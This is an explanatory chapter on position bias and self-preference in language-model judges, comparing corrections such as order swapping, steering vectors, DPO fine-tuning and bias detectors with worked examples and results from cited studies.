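A reward model scores one answer at a time. Many developers instead give an ordinary language model two answers and ask which is better. They use such judges to rank models, label preference pairs and decide which model should handle a request. A judge may favour the answer shown first, or one it generated. Neither position nor authorship makes an answer better, so both preferences fit the definition of a mechanical bias.

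### Judging both orders

The standard test for position bias is a permutation test. The tester shows the judge every pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and counts how often the verdict reverses. If 30 of 100 verdicts reverse, and in 24 of those the judge picks whichever answer comes first, it is biased towards the first position.

Reversals were common in models from 2024. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the choice depended on the order in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges on pairs of chatbot replies in which the better reply was known. Llama 3.1 8B chose the better reply 61% of the time with the pairs swapped, but it was right in both orders for only 35% of them. For GPT-4o, the figures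 were 67% and 54%. As on multiple-choice questions, accuracy alone did not reveal the problem, because it stayed about the same when the replies were swapped.

Averaging the two verdicts removes a constant position bias. Treat the judge's log-odds for answer A over answer B as a sum:

log-odds of A = quality + position + authorship

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. With A first, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.5, so the judge chooses it 82% of the time. With A second, they are −0.5, and the judge chooses it 38% of the time. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.5, the difference in quality.

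Now suppose the judge wrote B, and its preference for its own text lowers the log-odds for A by 0.8. The log-odds become 0.7 and −1.3, with an average of −0.3, so the judge picks its own answer even though A is better. Swapping the answers reverses the position term but not the authorship term, because authorship moves with the text, so adding more orderings would not help.

### When the judge's own answer is better

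*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) attributes self-preference to familiarity. A judge tends to give high marks to text that it would have been likely to write, so GPT-4 may favour systems built on GPT-4 even where people see no difference in quality. One precaution is to use a judge from a model family that none of the tested systems use. Some bias may remain, because different families are trained on overlapping text.

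A judge that often prefers its own answers may simply write better ones. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore use an outside standard, such as an answer key or a panel of other models, to divide the pairs into two groups. A vote for the judge's own answer is legitimate if that answer is better and illegitimate if it is worse. The overall bias is

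bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − j)

where a is the share of pairs in which the judge's answer is better, u is its rate of voting for its own worse answers and j is its rate of voting for its own better ones. Suppose the judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and it votes for itself in 54 of those and in 20 of the other 40. The bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. This matches a direct count, since the judge chose itself 74 times and deserved to win 60 times.

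The 20 undeserved votes still don't prove self-preference, because the judge itself got those questions wrong and may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues replace the judge's bad answer with an equally bad answer from another model and have the judge vote again. If the judge votes for the other model's bad answer in 18 of the 40 cases, authorship explains only two of the 20 votes.

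The table shows how much this control changed some of their results. The last column is the percentage-point difference between how often the judge voted for its own worse answers and how often it voted for other models' worse answers.

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | School competition maths (MATH-500) | 54.1% | 20.0 |
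| Llama 3.1 8B | School competition maths (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4% | 3.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries (XSUM) | 50.0% | −19.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was strongest in larger models and in the Qwen2.5 family. Having the judge reason before voting, which earlier research had recommended, reduced the bias in some cases and increased it in others.

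The control may remove too much. If judges favour familiar text, they will also favour other models that write as they do, and the control subtracts that preference as if it were ordinary error. It therefore measures only the judge's preference for its own answer, which is narrower than a preference for its own style.

### Building a steering vector

A prompt can tell a judge to ignore authorship, and training can change its weights. A steering vector instead changes its activations while it runs. Contrastive activation addition, a common way to build one, has five steps:

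1. Collect two sets of examples that differ in the behaviour to be changed, such as comparisons the judge decided fairly and comparisons in which it wrongly chose itself.
2. Run the model on all of them and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last tokens of the text.
3. Average the activations in each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is the vector v.
4. Try several layers and strengths on examples set aside for the purpose, and keep the combination that works best.
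5. While the model handles new prompts, add the vector to its activations at that layer.

In symbols,

v = mean of h_fair − mean of h_biased

h_new = h + αv

where h is the list of activations and α is the strength. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (2, 1) on fair decisions and (1, 4) on biased ones. The vector is (1, −3). With α at 0.5, activations of (1.5, 3) on a new prompt become (2, 1.5). Unlike null-space projection, a steering vector moves every input by the same amount, including inputs that needed no correction.

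The two sets of examples must differ only in the bias being studied. In their first attempt, Huang and colleagues put a warning against bias in one set of prompts and none in the other. A probe learned to detect the warning, so it could tell the sets apart with more than 99% accuracy even from the earliest layers, where a model has done little to process the meaning of the text. They then gave both sets the same kind of guidance, except that it recommended the biased shortcut in one set and discouraged it in the other. The probes still averaged over 93% accuracy, but they may have been detecting the recommendation rather than a bias in the model's own decisions.

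### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, compared steering with prompting and retraining. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 each summarised 1,000 news articles, and Llama then judged which summary was better. The majority vote of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) served as the reference verdict. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict. They used two versions of the prompt, only one of which identified the summary Llama had written.

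They built one kind of vector from mean activations, as above. For the second kind, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made Llama more likely to vote for GPT-3.5's summary on pairs where Llama had wrongly chosen its own. They applied the vectors at layer 14 of 32. They retrained the judge with DPO on the panel's choices. The table shows how often each correction changed Llama's vote. A perfect correction would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the other two.

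| Correction | Own summary, wrongly chosen | Own summary, rightly chosen | GPT-3.5's summary, rightly chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Mean-difference vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Mean-difference vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The mean-difference vectors reversed nearly all of Llama's unjustified votes for itself, but also nearly all the justified ones. They overcorrected, making Llama almost always vote against itself whether or not its summary was better. The choice of examples is a likely cause. If most of the fair decisions were votes for GPT-3.5, the difference between the averages would reflect which model Llama voted for as well as the bias.

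Such a correction may help or hurt, depending on how often the judge was already right. Suppose that out of 100 votes, Llama wrongly chooses itself in 30, rightly chooses itself in 40 and rightly chooses GPT-3.5 in 30, for a total of 70 right votes. At the rates in the table, the mean-difference vector with hidden authors would lower that total to 57, while DPO would raise it to 78. Counting how often Llama chose itself would not reveal the vector's drop in accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues report that steering brought Llama's average probability of choosing itself close to the panel's, but a judge can match that average and still vote wrongly on many pairs.

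DPO's advantage may be smaller than it looks. It was trained on all three kinds of vote, so its results overstate its performance if the test included the same pairs. The panel's decisions, which serve as the standard, are also least reliable for the unjustified votes, which matter most. People who checked 283 of the decisions agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of those that labelled a vote for Llama's own summary unjustified. On most of those pairs, human readers apparently sided with Llama, so reversing 97% of such votes may not have been an improvement.

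To test prompting, Barzdukas and colleagues warned Llama that judges tend to prefer their own writing and told it to choose its own summary only if it was objectively better. This changed none of the unjustified votes. According to their table, it also changed every justified vote for Llama's own summary and 88% of its votes for GPT-3.5. A general warning is very unlikely to change all the justified votes and none of the unjustified ones, so the 100% and 88% may be the shares of votes that stayed the same.

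The experiment also predates Roytburg and colleagues' control, which several of the same researchers helped develop. Roytburg and colleagues now caution that corrections for self-preference may be acting on votes that reflect only uncertainty. They did not apply the control to Llama's news summaries, but the two judges they did test on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed no excess preference for their own.

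### Steering against cognitive biases

*CogBias* applied mean-difference vectors to four groups of biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Two of the groups include mechanical biases: a dependence on order when comparing two items, and a preference for the first option in opinion surveys. The other two cover social stereotypes and errors of judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number. With the best layer and strength for each group, the share of biased responses fell by 26% to 32%.

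The researchers' own checks cast doubt on whether the reduction in bias depends on the learned vectors. They repeated the test at a strength of 1.5 with 100 random directions. The learned vectors lowered the bias score by 0.116 to 0.130, and the random ones lowered it by 0.087 to 0.145 on average. None of the eight differences between learned and random vectors was statistically significant. The random ones did better in three of the eight cases, including both models on the survey questions, although Huang and colleagues say that the learned vectors were consistently slightly better. A vector made for one group of biases also worked about as well on the others.

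A general disruption of the model's computation would explain all of these results. If a model reliably picks the first option, almost any disruption will make it do so less often. A lower bias score is therefore weak evidence that a vector specifically targets the bias, and any claim that it does should include a test against random vectors of the same length.

Such a disturbance would probably also harm other abilities. *CogBias* reports almost no loss for Llama on 25 general benchmarks, but it tested Llama at a strength of 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. The larger reductions needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. The paper tested Qwen at a high strength for two groups. With the vector for errors of judgement at 2.2, Qwen lost 19.0 points on average and 50.5 on a set of medical questions. For survey questions, a strength of 0.1 was enough to lower Qwen's bias score by 0.15,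 and Qwen lost 1.1 points.

Instructing the models to attend only to content made their survey answers much less dependent on position (a 40.5% improvement on the paper's measure), but it made no useful difference when they compared two items, as a judge does.

### Vectors that fail to transfer

A steering vector made for one model is usually meaningless in another. Llama and Qwen were trained separately, so the hundredth activation in one has no connection with the hundredth in the other. In *CogBias*, the two models' directions for the same bias had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, so they were almost perpendicular. A probe trained on one model performed at chance on the other.

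The procedure itself can also fail on a closely related model. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (ICML 2026), Liu and Sreedhar compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on another model's written reasoning. They used 470 questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as one that ignores how rare a condition is. They added a probe's direction at different strengths on the three types of question that misled the models most.

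For Llama, the effect was large and steady. The share of tempting wrong answers rose from 31% at one end of the range to 69% at the other, and none of the output was incoherent. For the distilled model, the share moved up and down by at most 5 points across the four layers tested, including the one where a probe detected the bias best. The distilled model's activations contained information about the bias, but pushing them along the steering direction did not control the answer.

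One possible reason is that the distilled model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Liu and Sreedhar found that the direction separating biased from unbiased cases changed during this reasoning, so a fixed vector may fit only part of the text. They don't treat this as proof, and they limit their claim to fixed vectors of this kind. A vector that adapts as the reasoning proceeds might work.

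*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve reasoning transferred successfully to other models of the same family. Those vectors were trained on a task rather than computed as a difference between averages, and they were not meant to remove a bias.

Even within one model, steering affects some prompts much less than others. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 affected almost all of them, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic.

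### Training a judge on swapped pairs

The data-level fix for position bias is to include every training pair in both orders. If A is the better answer, the label is "1" in the copy that lists A first and "2" in the copy that lists it second. Always voting "1" is then right exactly half the time, so training doesn't reward it. As with shuffled multiple-choice questions, though, ordinary training doesn't directly require the judge to pick the same answer in both copies.

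Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct self-preference, and neither does averaging, because the judge can still favor its own answer in both copies. Correcting it requires labels from another source, such as the panel of other models used in the DPO experiment.

Yang and colleagues compared their own method, a separate bias detector, with two trained judges and with a prompt instruction. The detector is a small reasoning model that reads the comparison and the judge's verdict, writes an analysis and decides whether the verdict was biased. If it finds bias, the judge sees the analysis and votes again. The judge's weights stay the same, so the method also works with closed models. Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,670 analyses by a larger model, keeping only those that reached the correct conclusion about bias.

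The table gives results for four tests, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. In the length test, the right answer is a bare number and the wrong one is a full solution. In the majority test, the prompt includes a claim that 90% of people prefer the worse answer. In the tone test, the right answer sounds sad or frustrated and the wrong ones sound cheerful. The figures for the position test are the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, and those for the other three are accuracy.

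| Test | No correction | Instruction to avoid the bias | Skywork, a trained judge | 8B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 56.2% | 57.6% | 59.2% | 94.0% |
| Position | 53.4% | 55.8% | 60.6% | 61.4% |
| Majority | 65.6% | 66.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% |
| Tone | 86.1% | 85.6% | 61.4% | 90.0% |

Training and the detector improved the position result by about the same amount, and the instruction helped less. But Skywork did much worse than the untrained model on tone, and the other trained judge, Prometheus 2, scored below the untrained model on all four tests, with 39.4% on position. So training a judge does not by itself make it less biased. This comparison does not isolate the effect of swapped pairs, because the trained judges differ from the untrained model in much more than the order of their training examples.

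The detector's large gain on length may be partly overcorrection. The short answer is always right in that test, so a judge that always chose it would score 100%. With the detector, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right on 92.0% of the pairs in which the correct answer was a bare number. But it was right on only 44.0% of the questions both in that form and when the correct answer included its working, so it got at most 52% of the pairs with working right. The detector may have solved the problems and passed on the answers, or it may have led the judge to choose the shorter one. Yang and colleagues found that a version trained without written analyses did learn to treat short answers as right. A test with short wrong answers would show which explanation is correct.

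The detector raised consistency by an average of 7.2 percentage points across the eight judges and took 6.6 seconds per comparison. A simpler way to handle position bias is to ask the judge again with the answers swapped. This takes one more query and finds every reversal, and the user can then count those pairs as ties.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *AxBench*, using two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts for each combination of model and layer. The methods that needed labelled examples had 144 per concept, half with the concept and half without.

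A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it answered the request and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any point makes the final score 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A vector so strong that the model writes only about the bridge therefore scores badly. The researchers chose the vector's strength using half of the requests and measured the result on the other half.

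Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. Of the methods that act on activations, only ReFT-r1, which trains its vector on the labelled examples, came close to them. Simple mean-difference vectors did worse at steering, but were among the best at detecting whether a text contained the concept. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering* (Bao, 2026) lists scores of 0.698 for prompting and 0.701 for a light form of fine-tuning for one layer of the smaller model, so the gap between those two can be very small.

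Features from sparse autoencoders also did poorly. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the poor result. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, the method came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark.

The ranking may not carry over to mechanical bias, because *AxBench* tests whether a method can add something to the output. Prompts suit that task because the user only has to ask for the bridge. But the instructions tried by Yang and colleagues and by Barzdukas and colleagues did little to remove a preference for the first answer. *AxBench* also has no equivalent of the justified votes in the judging experiment, where the right correction depends on the case.

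The methods ranked differently in a comparison closer to removing a bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could judge an argument by its logic, regardless of how believable the content made its conclusion seem. Its scores combine accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by the content.

| Model and language | Steering | Fine-tuning | Prompt to reason step by step |
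|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 95.0 | 98.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, languages with little training text | 65.3 | 70.1 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 98.3 | 98.8 | 69.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, languages with little training text | 76.6 | 77.0 | 53.6 |

On this task, steering clearly beat prompting and came close to fine-tuning. The task may suit a fixed vector unusually well because an argument's content never affects whether it is valid, so the vector can remove all of content's influence. Position should likewise have no influence on a judgment, but some self-preference can be justified. Steering also suppressed information that other tasks need, and at high strengths the models did much worse on questions of fact, so a user would have to apply the vector only to the task it was made for.

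### Steering during training and screening the data

A steering vector can also help with fixes to the training data. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are steering vectors for character traits. A program builds one from a plain-language description of the trait and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes several uses. Subtracting the vector after training suppresses a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Adding it during fine-tuning can keep the model from acquiring the trait, and developers can also use it to screen training data.

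Adding the steering vector for an unwanted trait during training can prevent a model from learning that trait. Suppose the training examples would normally push the model's activations three units towards flattery. If the software adds those three units during training, the model can fit the examples without changing its weights in that direction. The flattery disappears when the software stops adding the vector. The trained model then needs no intervention, whereas subtracting the vector afterwards would require one every time the model runs.

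The same procedure might work for a judge that has to learn from unbalanced comparisons. The developer would add a vector for "choose the first answer" during training and remove it afterwards. But persona vectors represent character traits, and success with those would not show that a position bias has a usable direction. The random-vector results in *CogBias* are a reason to check that first.

A developer can screen the data for position bias without a vector by counting how often the first answer wins, then correct the bias by adding copies with the answers swapped. A vector would be more useful for a bias that is hard to count, such as a preference for text that resembles the judge's own. Even then, removing every example that scores high on the vector would also discard cases in which the answer resembling the judge's own was better.
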